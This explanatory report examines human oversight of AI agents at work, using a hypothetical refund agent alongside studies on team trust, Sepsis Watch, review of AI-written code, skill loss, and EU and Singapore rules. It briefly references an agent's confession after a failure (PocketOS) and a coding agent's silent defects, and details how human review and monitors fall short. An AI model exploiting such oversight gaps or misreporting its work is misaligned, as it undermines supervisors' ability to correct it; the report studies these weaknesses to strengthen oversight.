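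Teams formed for an experiment have little shared history. In a real team, colleagues know whose judgment to trust, which could make distrust spread faster. But they may also see the agent's work every day and be able to check a rumour themselves.

Distrust may spread more easily than trust because people talk about an agent's errors but rarely mention the refunds it settled correctly. Retelling can also make one error seem like several. Suppose a supervisor finds a £300 refund that should have been £30 and tells two colleagues. A newcomer hears about it from all three, each telling it a little differently, and may think the agent has made three large errors. If the team's shared list has one entry per error, with the ticket number, he can see that the stories are about the same refund.

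Teams shouldn't try to stop people complaining about an agent, because a complaint can be the quickest way to learn where it fails. If the complaint is specific, such as "It paid the full price on a two-for-one offer", colleagues know which refunds to check and can keep trusting the agent's other work, whereas "The agent is useless" gives them nothing to check.

### When a machine joins the team

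Adding a machine to a team can make the team perform worse even if the machine does its own part well. In *Super Mario Meets AI* (2023), Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski had people play a cooperative video game in small teams, then replaced one person in some teams with an automated player. The automated player was good at the game, but these teams performed and coordinated less well, and their members trusted the team less. The declines were larger in weaker teams. These were laboratory teams playing a fast game in which players have to anticipate each other, so the loss could be smaller in office work with clear handovers.

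Team size may also matter. Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, compared human and AI teammates in teams of two and three. People in teams of two trusted an AI teammate less than a human one, according to PsyPost's *Trust in human vs AI teammates depends on team size, study finds*. In teams of three, people found AI and human teammates about equally trustworthy. In the first experiment, 494 people from a German university imagined working for a smartphone company, so the result is weak evidence about teams that have used an agent for months.

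A failure can also change how people behave towards the machine. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023) paired each of 54 people with a virtual robot in a game where they moved boxes out of a house. One partner could carry a light box, but a heavy box needed both, and either could call for help. Everyone played twice, and for half of them the robot began to fail in the second game, breaking eight boxes and putting others in the wrong place.

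| Change from first to second game | Robot kept working | Robot failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot (1 to 5) | 4.15 to 4.02 | 4.15 to 1.44 |
| Liking for the robot (1 to 5) | 4.10 to 4.27 | 4.42 to 2.27 |
| Seconds taken to respond to its calls for help | 12 to 7 | 15 to 30 |

The response times varied so widely that a few very slow people may account for much of the increase. Other behaviour, such as how often people asked the robot for help, showed no clear change.

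The researchers conclude that the failure made people less trustworthy teammates. This seems harsh, because when a robot keeps dropping boxes, it makes sense to carry the light ones alone. Of the 27 people whose robot failed, 22 mentioned its performance or their trust in it when they explained why they had changed strategy. The researchers accept that some of what they measured could have been people trying to work efficiently.

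A supervisor who answers an agent's questions slowly can make it look worse than it is. Suppose an agent that handles refunds asks a supervisor which of two kettles arrived broken. If she distrusts the agent and leaves its questions until last, refunds arrive late, customers complain, and the complaints reinforce her distrust. The team should therefore record how long the agent waits for answers separately from how many refunds it gets wrong.

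### How nurses made Sepsis Watch work

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and patients do better with early treatment. In November 2018, the emergency department at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using Sepsis Watch, which uses a patient's records to estimate the risk of developing sepsis. It is a predictive model, not an agent, since it takes no action itself. Elish and Watkins (2020) studied its introduction for Data & Society in *Repairing Innovation*.

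Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team watched the risk scores on a tablet. When a score was high, a nurse phoned the emergency doctor in charge of the patient. The doctor decided whether to treat the patient for sepsis, and the nurse then kept track of the treatment.

These calls were awkward. A nurse from another department was phoning a busy doctor about a patient the nurse had usually not examined, because of a score neither could explain. The calls also went against the usual hierarchy, in which doctors direct nurses. The nurses made the calls work by reading the patient's chart first, so that they could discuss her condition as well as her score. They also learned when to call and how to raise a concern without seeming to tell the doctor what to do.

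Elish and Watkins call this "repair work", the effort to mend a routine that a new technology has disrupted. It is easy to overlook because the official description of the system includes only a score and a phone call.

*The Human Body Is a Black Box* (Sendak, Elish and colleagues, 2020) describes how the developers worked with clinicians to define the problem, left diagnosis to doctors and kept asking for feedback. The model's scores came without explanations, so trust had to come from these relationships and from experience with the system. *AI on the Front Lines* (Kellogg, Sendak and Balu, 2022) concludes from AI projects at Duke that front-line staff resist a tool that adds to their work when someone else gets most of the benefit.

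The Sepsis Watch evidence comes from a real workplace, but only one. The field study relied on interviews and observation, so it can't show how much trust rose or which step raised it. Elish had also written a paper with the developers. Still, the nurses' methods would suit a refund supervisor who has to tell the warehouse that the agent has flagged a faulty batch. She will be more convincing if she reads the customers' messages first.

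### A bank that reversed its job cuts

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to handle calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts, admitting that its assessment had not considered everything relevant.

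The bank reversed the job cuts but kept the bot, and the public accounts don't show what happened to staff's trust in the bot or the managers. The case is still a reason not to treat distrust among staff as a problem to fix, because the people answering the phones had evidence about the workload that the managers' figure missed. Clinicians at Duke could raise such objections while the developers were still designing the system, whereas at the bank they came out in a public dispute.

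### Do apologies work?

Much of the research on trust repair uses robots. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Robinette, Howard and Wagner had 319 people follow a robot through a simulated office evacuation after it had made a mistake. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had people work with a robot that failed repeatedly and responded each time with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. The table lists their results alongside two findings about other systems, one from the spacecraft experiment described earlier and one from a 2018 study of forecasting by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey.

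| Attempt at repair | What happened | How long researchers followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Apology or promise | Worked when the robot next asked for trust, but not straight after the mistake; did not fully restore trust after repeated failures | One session |
| Explanation | Worked about as well as an apology after repeated failures | One session |
| Denial | Worked least well | One session |
| A run of correct work | About twenty correct diagnoses made up for one early failure | Two hours |
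| Some control over the result | People were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly | One session |

None of these results shows whether a repair lasts for weeks, and all come from individuals, not teams. The last row is about people's willingness to use a model they know is imperfect, which may differ from their willingness to return to one they have stopped using.

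*The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, a study of human-AI teams, reports that an AI teammate's unethical actions affected nearly every measure of trust in it, but that trust was back to its first-mission level by the third mission. Trust had no significant link to individual performance, so a recovery in trust doesn't necessarily mean better work.

An agent's apology is no better evidence than the PocketOS agent's confession. A manager's promise is better evidence if she can keep it, for example by removing the agent's permission to settle special offers.

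Unlike the other methods, narrowing the agent's scope in this way makes sense whether or not the distrust is justified. If the agent is bad at special offers, the shop stops losing money on them. If it isn't, staff can find out they were wrong, because they still see its work on ordinary refunds and can test it on old special offers without paying out any money.

### Should the team trust the agent again?

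A manager is justified in trying to raise trust only if the agent has become more reliable or staff had underrated it. If the agent still misreads dates, distrust protects the shop because staff keep checking its work. A persuasive apology would then do more harm than a clumsy one, because staff would stop checking.

But continuing to distrust a reliable agent is also expensive. Suppose the agent settles 200 refunds a day, and a person needs six minutes to settle each one by hand. At £20 an hour, doing them all by hand costs £400 a day, while each error costs the shop £20 on average.

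| Share of refunds the agent gets wrong | Daily cost of its errors | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | £80 | Use the agent |
| 10% | £400 | No difference |
| 15% | £600 | Work by hand |

If an update raised the error rate to 15%, the team would be right to stop using the agent. But if the team kept doing the work by hand for another 20 working days after a fix brought the rate back to 2%, its distrust would cost £6,400. These figures leave out the mistakes people make by hand, which would raise the cost, and the time spent checking the agent's work, which would lower it.

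*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) argues that trust needs managing all the time, not only after a failure. It points out that trust rises and falls even in normal operation, and that tasks require different amounts of it. The aim should be enough trust for the task. The paper proposes measuring signs of trust during the work, adapting the robot's behaviour in response, and varying how much the robot does by itself.

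The proposal concerns mobile robots in dangerous places, but the idea of "enough trust for the task" also applies to the refund team, which needs less trust in an agent that drafts emails than in one that pays out money. Adapting the agent's behaviour to people's trust is riskier. If software detected that a supervisor was checking more often and made the agent sound more confident, her trust might rise when it should have fallen. It would be safer to give the agent less to do alone until someone finds out why she is worried.

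After a fix, the team can work out how much evidence it needs before relaxing its checks. Suppose the agent used to get 5% of refunds with ambiguous dates wrong. If the fix changed nothing, the agent would still get 20 such refunds right in a row 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), so a clean run of 20 proves little. A clean run of 60 would happen only about 5% of the time. The team should therefore run about 60 old refunds in the test copy before it relaxes its checks on dates, all with ambiguous dates, because refunds with clear dates would not test for this fault.

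The colleague who found the original error is a good person to run this test. She knows what the error looks like, and the research on teammates suggests that others will believe her if she says it is fixed. The manager should let her report the result herself, including any new errors she finds.

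## What must an employer provide for supervision to work?

Even a well-trained supervisor needs her employer to give her time to check an agent's work, authority to stop it and enough practice to recognize mistakes such as a wrong refund. The best evidence from workplaces that use AI agents concerns time. Evidence on lost skill comes from pilots, doctors and programmers, not from people who supervise agents. European law will require some employers to provide supervisors who are competent and trained and who have real authority, but not before December 2027.

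### When output outgrows review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within twelve months by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

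By the end, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. That average covers the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. AI accounts for only part of the increase. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, their main estimate was that AI had multiplied a developer's output by 1.46.

More people were also writing code, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each handled about twice as many pull requests as before.

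| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, but the total grew faster. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. On these figures, people reviewed roughly 211 of them, up from 89, and commented on 65, up from 39. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Silent approvals don't prove carelessness, because someone may read a change carefully and have nothing to say.

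The thinner review did no obvious damage. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But these measures would miss many silent defects, because nobody undoes a change until someone notices it is wrong.

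The company had unlimited AI tools and chose its own target, so other employers may see smaller gains in output and less strain on reviewers. Public code projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects at 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did, but this gap disappeared once the analysis adjusted for differences between contributors. The review rate for "fleet operators", a group whose work is reviewed especially rarely, fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their work already received less review than other contributors' before coding agents were in use, so AI can't explain the whole difference.

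Scrutiny may also be weakest where it is most useful. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, most pull requests co-written by a person and an AI closed without an explicit review. Those from people with little ownership of the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

### How many refunds can one person check in a shift?

Suppose the refund supervisor works eight hours. She spends one hour on breaks and three on other duties, such as settling refunds the agent can't handle, which leaves four hours for checking. As in the earlier example, she needs two minutes to read a refund and four minutes to find her place again after an interruption.

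| How she works | Refunds checked in four hours |
|---|---|
| One at a time, as they arrive | 40 |
| In batches of five | 85 |
| In eight sittings of half an hour | 104 |
| In the same sittings, with ten extra minutes for each refund she stops | about 80 |

The sittings last half an hour because of Bainbridge's point that people can watch a quiet display effectively for only about that long. The last row uses the earlier error rates, at which the reviewer stops about 6% of the refunds she reads.

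One supervisor can therefore check about 80 of the day's 200 refunds. If reading a refund takes five minutes instead of two, she can check only about 37. The manager should time twenty real checks before deciding how much work the agent may do.

Now suppose the agent's workload doubles to 400 refunds a day, 100 of them special offers, and the shop still has one supervisor. She could keep checking 80 carefully, or check 160 in half the time each. If she carefully checks 80 special offers and detects 60% of the errors, she will catch 4.8 a day at the earlier error rates (10% for special offers and 1% for ordinary refunds). If she checks 160 quickly, she can cover every special offer and 60 ordinary refunds, which would contain 10.6 errors. She would have to detect just over 45% of those to catch as many. If hurrying halves her detection rate to 30%, she will catch only 3.2.

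A backlog makes it tempting to rush. If the written criteria hold 100 refunds a day for review and the supervisor can check 80, 100 customers are waiting by the end of the working week. The manager can pay for more checking time, slow the agent down or let more small refunds through unchecked. Letting them through may be the right choice, but the manager should make it openly rather than leave it to a tired supervisor at the end of the day. Similarly, He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and to monitor which code people no longer read.

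### Who takes the blame?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish, who later studied Sepsis Watch, argued that a human operator can absorb blame in the same way. When a complex automated system fails, responsibility tends to fall on the nearest person, even if she had little control over what the system did. This protects the reputations of the system and its designers.

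A fatal crash in Arizona shows how hard it can be to divide the blame between an employer and an operator. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car that was being tested hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. Nobody can take over in that time. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

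US crash investigators concluded that the operator had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and failing to guard against their complacency. The company had given one person a dull job that people are known to do badly, and had too few safeguards for when her attention slipped.

On the refund team, this could happen through a single log line with "approved by" and a supervisor's name. If she wrongly approved a £5,000 refund, the manager should also find out how many refunds were waiting that day, what her screen showed and whether she was free to pause the agent. He can then plant a copy of the refund among several colleagues' checks. If four out of five also approve it, disciplining her won't prevent the next error.

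She also needs permission to pause the agent without asking anyone. Suppose a one-hour pause delays 25 refunds, at a cost of £2 each, and would prevent £600 of repeated errors if her suspicion is right. The pause is worthwhile if the chance that she is right is above £50 ÷ £600, or about 8%. At that threshold, eleven out of twelve justified pauses will turn out to be unnecessary. A manager who judges each pause by its result will teach her to stop pausing, so he should ask whether she followed the written criteria instead.

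Pay and targets can undermine this permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends removing targets that discourage scrutiny, such as those for output volume, and not assigning oversight to anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved. In a small shop, there may be nobody who is entirely independent, but the manager can at least make sure the person who approves refunds isn't paid according to how many she closes.

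### When authority doesn't correct unfair advice

Authority alone doesn't make people correct a system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some participants worked with an AI designed to be fair, and others with one that discriminated.

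Gaudeul and colleagues told a conference that participants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. The fair AI reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. The Commission's own account (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

The participants were professionals making the kind of decision they make at work, and they could reject the AI's advice. But the AI only gave recommendations, so the experiment is weaker evidence about stopping an agent halfway through a task.

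One likely reason for the result is that discrimination is hard to see in a single case. A recommendation to reject one applicant can look reasonable, and the pattern may appear only across hundreds of decisions. If so, telling people to watch for unfairness helps little unless they can see the totals across decisions.

Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 requests in a month, and 200 come from customers who write in imperfect English. It refuses 16 of those (8%) and 32 of the other 800 (4%). No single refusal looks odd, but chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in fifty months. The gap could still have an innocent cause, such as the first group sending more requests after the deadline. Someone should read the 16 refusals to find out. The employer has to produce the monthly table of refusal rates, because a supervisor who sees one ticket at a time can't.

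### How automation wears away skill

Bainbridge warned that operators lose skills they don't use, and later research suggests that some skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognizing a failed instrument.

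If the pilots' results carry over to refund work, a supervisor who has spent a year with the agent could still operate the payment screen but struggle to work out what a customer is owed under an unusual offer, a skill she needs to judge the agent's answer. However, the study tested only sixteen pilots in one simulator, and it compared their skills at one point in time instead of tracking any decline.

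Four centres in Poland introduced AI that helps doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors there performed without AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards.

The fall is large and came within months, among experienced doctors. But the study was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomized trial, so changes in patients or workload could account for part of the fall. It also can't show whether the doctors had lost a skill or had just become less attentive when the AI was off. Practice should help with a lost skill, while inattention may call for fewer cases or more breaks.

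People who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those who used AI did not finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is close to what a supervisor does.

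How people used the assistant also seemed to matter, since those who asked it to explain ideas scored better than those who let it write the code. But participants chose how to use it, so the more curious or capable programmers may have asked more questions. The assistant was also a chatbot rather than an agent, and the study tested learning over about an hour, not months at work.

Staff don't need to keep every skill an agent takes over. A skill is worth maintaining if they need it to judge the agent's work, or to do the work themselves when the agent is unavailable. The refund team, for example, needs to be able to apply the refund policy to difficult cases but probably doesn't need to type fast.

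### Remedies and how well anyone has tested them

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi) argues that supervising an agent weakens the abilities that supervision requires, and proposes that organizations respond in several ways.

- **Skill:** Staff regularly do the underlying task without AI, or rotate between assisted and unassisted work.
- **Fatigue:** The organization enforces breaks and divides long or high-stakes supervision among several people.
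- **Attention:** Software asks the supervisor for her own answer before it shows the agent's, or asks at important moments what evidence would change her mind.
- **Monitoring:** The organization watches for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, or for supervisors who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. It can also plant known errors, and respond to missed ones with a break, a change of task or retraining.

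Mitchell and her co-authors have not tested this set of remedies, and they call for research that would. Some of the remedies have been used elsewhere, such as planted weapons in baggage screening, while others are new. They also acknowledge that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes, and that people may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

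To practise reasoning without the agent, each supervisor on the refund team could settle ten randomly chosen refunds a week by hand, including a few special offers, before seeing what the agent did with them. At six minutes each, this takes an hour and costs £20. Comparing her answers with the agent's also serves as an audit. If she takes longer every month or her decisions depart from the policy more often, she probably needs more practice. New staff could settle their first hundred refunds without the agent, since they still have to learn the skill.

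### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act divides these responsibilities between the organizations that supply AI systems (providers) and those that use them (deployers). Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. A refund agent is probably not high-risk. A shop outside the EU falls under the Act only in certain cases, such as when people in the EU use the agent's output.

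| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Measures to support AI literacy among staff |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Oversight by people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |

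The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It weakened Article 4 of the EU AI Act, which had required organizations to ensure, as best they could, a sufficient level of AI literacy. According to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), organizations must still take measures to support AI literacy, but no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, quotes a definition that covers the skills and understanding needed to use AI in an informed way and to recognize its risks.

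According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit, and by 12 months for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The duties for listed uses now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for products on 2 August 2028. One reason, according to the preamble to the Omnibus (formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), was that delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance harder than expected.

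Article 14, as the EU adopted it in 2024, requires the system to enable its overseers to understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. The spacecraft experiment shows that this last requirement is weak by itself, since most of the students who had only been warned missed the first silent fault.

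Article 26 of the same 2024 text comes closest to specifying what an employer must provide. It requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. But it sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. A court or regulator could interpret the "support" it requires as including enough time, but an employer can't tell from the article whether 80 checks a day is acceptable but 400 is too many.

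A shop with a low-risk refund agent could still face the stricter rules if it buys AI software to score its supervisors. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance, so the scoring software may be high-risk.

### Singapore's guidance on agents

In January 2026, IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital industries, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. This non-binding guidance recommends human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and for unusual behaviour, such as a delivery route twice as long as normal.

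IMDA recommends teaching overseers an agent's range of actions and its common failures, such as getting stuck in a loop after an error or relying on an outdated policy. Refresher training should cover new features and the mistakes users often make. IMDA also warns that agents may take over the simple tasks that new employees learn from. Employers should therefore identify the core skills of each job and give staff enough training and real work to maintain those skills. IMDA doesn't say how many hours this takes.

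IMDA revised the framework in May 2026, adding that overseers need expertise in the subject they supervise and that software should refuse an action by default when nobody is available to approve it. Under that default, the refund agent would hold a £140 payment overnight if nobody was available to approve it.

The revised framework also suggests tracking how often people override an agent, because a low rate may mean that they approve everything. Like a high approval rate, a low override rate is weak evidence of carelessness, and it can make the more accurate supervisor look careless. If 2% of refunds are wrong, a perfect supervisor overrides 2% of them, while one who catches 60% of the errors and wrongly stops 5% of the correct refunds overrides about 6%. An employer could tell the two apart by planting errors and reviewing the refunds each of them stopped.

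### Do oversight rules protect people or excuse bad systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms in government and argues that people generally can't do what the policies ask of them. He adds that the policies give agencies a reason to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, because officials can answer criticism by pointing to the human who makes the final decision. That human then takes the blame for the algorithm's mistakes.

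The refund team's figures show how this reassurance can mislead. Suppose the shop's owner will accept an agent only if no more than 0.5% of refunds go out wrong. The agent gets 2% wrong, so the manager promises that a person will review its work. The reviewer can check 80 of 200 refunds. If the errors are spread evenly and she catches 60% of those she sees, about 1.5% of all refunds will still go out wrong. Even if she caught every error in the refunds she checked, the figure would be 1.2%, more than twice the owner's limit.

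Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works before they use it. The public could then review the proposal and reject it. Walter (2023), writing about the AI Act, similarly argues that organizations should rely on human overseers only where they have proved effective for the specific use.

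There is also a good case for keeping the rules. Imperfect supervision still prevents some harm, as when the programmers fixed 28 of the coding agent's 71 silent defects. Oversight also has purposes beyond preventing errors. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, connects human oversight with accountability, empathy and non-discrimination. A customer whom the agent has wrongly denied a refund needs someone who can listen and change the decision, even if that person would not have spotted the error alone.

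Rules also give supervisors leverage with their employers. Someone who oversees a recruitment system will be able to cite Article 26 when she asks for training or for the authority to stop the system. Without the rule, an employer could remove the supervisor and keep the flawed system, and Green's argument gives no reason to expect that to turn out better.

Green's objection is strongest where a system would be unacceptable without its supervisor and nobody has measured how many errors she catches. An employer can ask whether the agent would still be acceptable if she caught no more errors than she has in tests with planted errors. An agent that issues £20 refunds may well be acceptable on those terms. The experiment with 1,411 professionals is a reason to doubt that an agent that rejects job applicants would be, and the employer should fix its recommendations or stop using them before adding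 another person to approve them.
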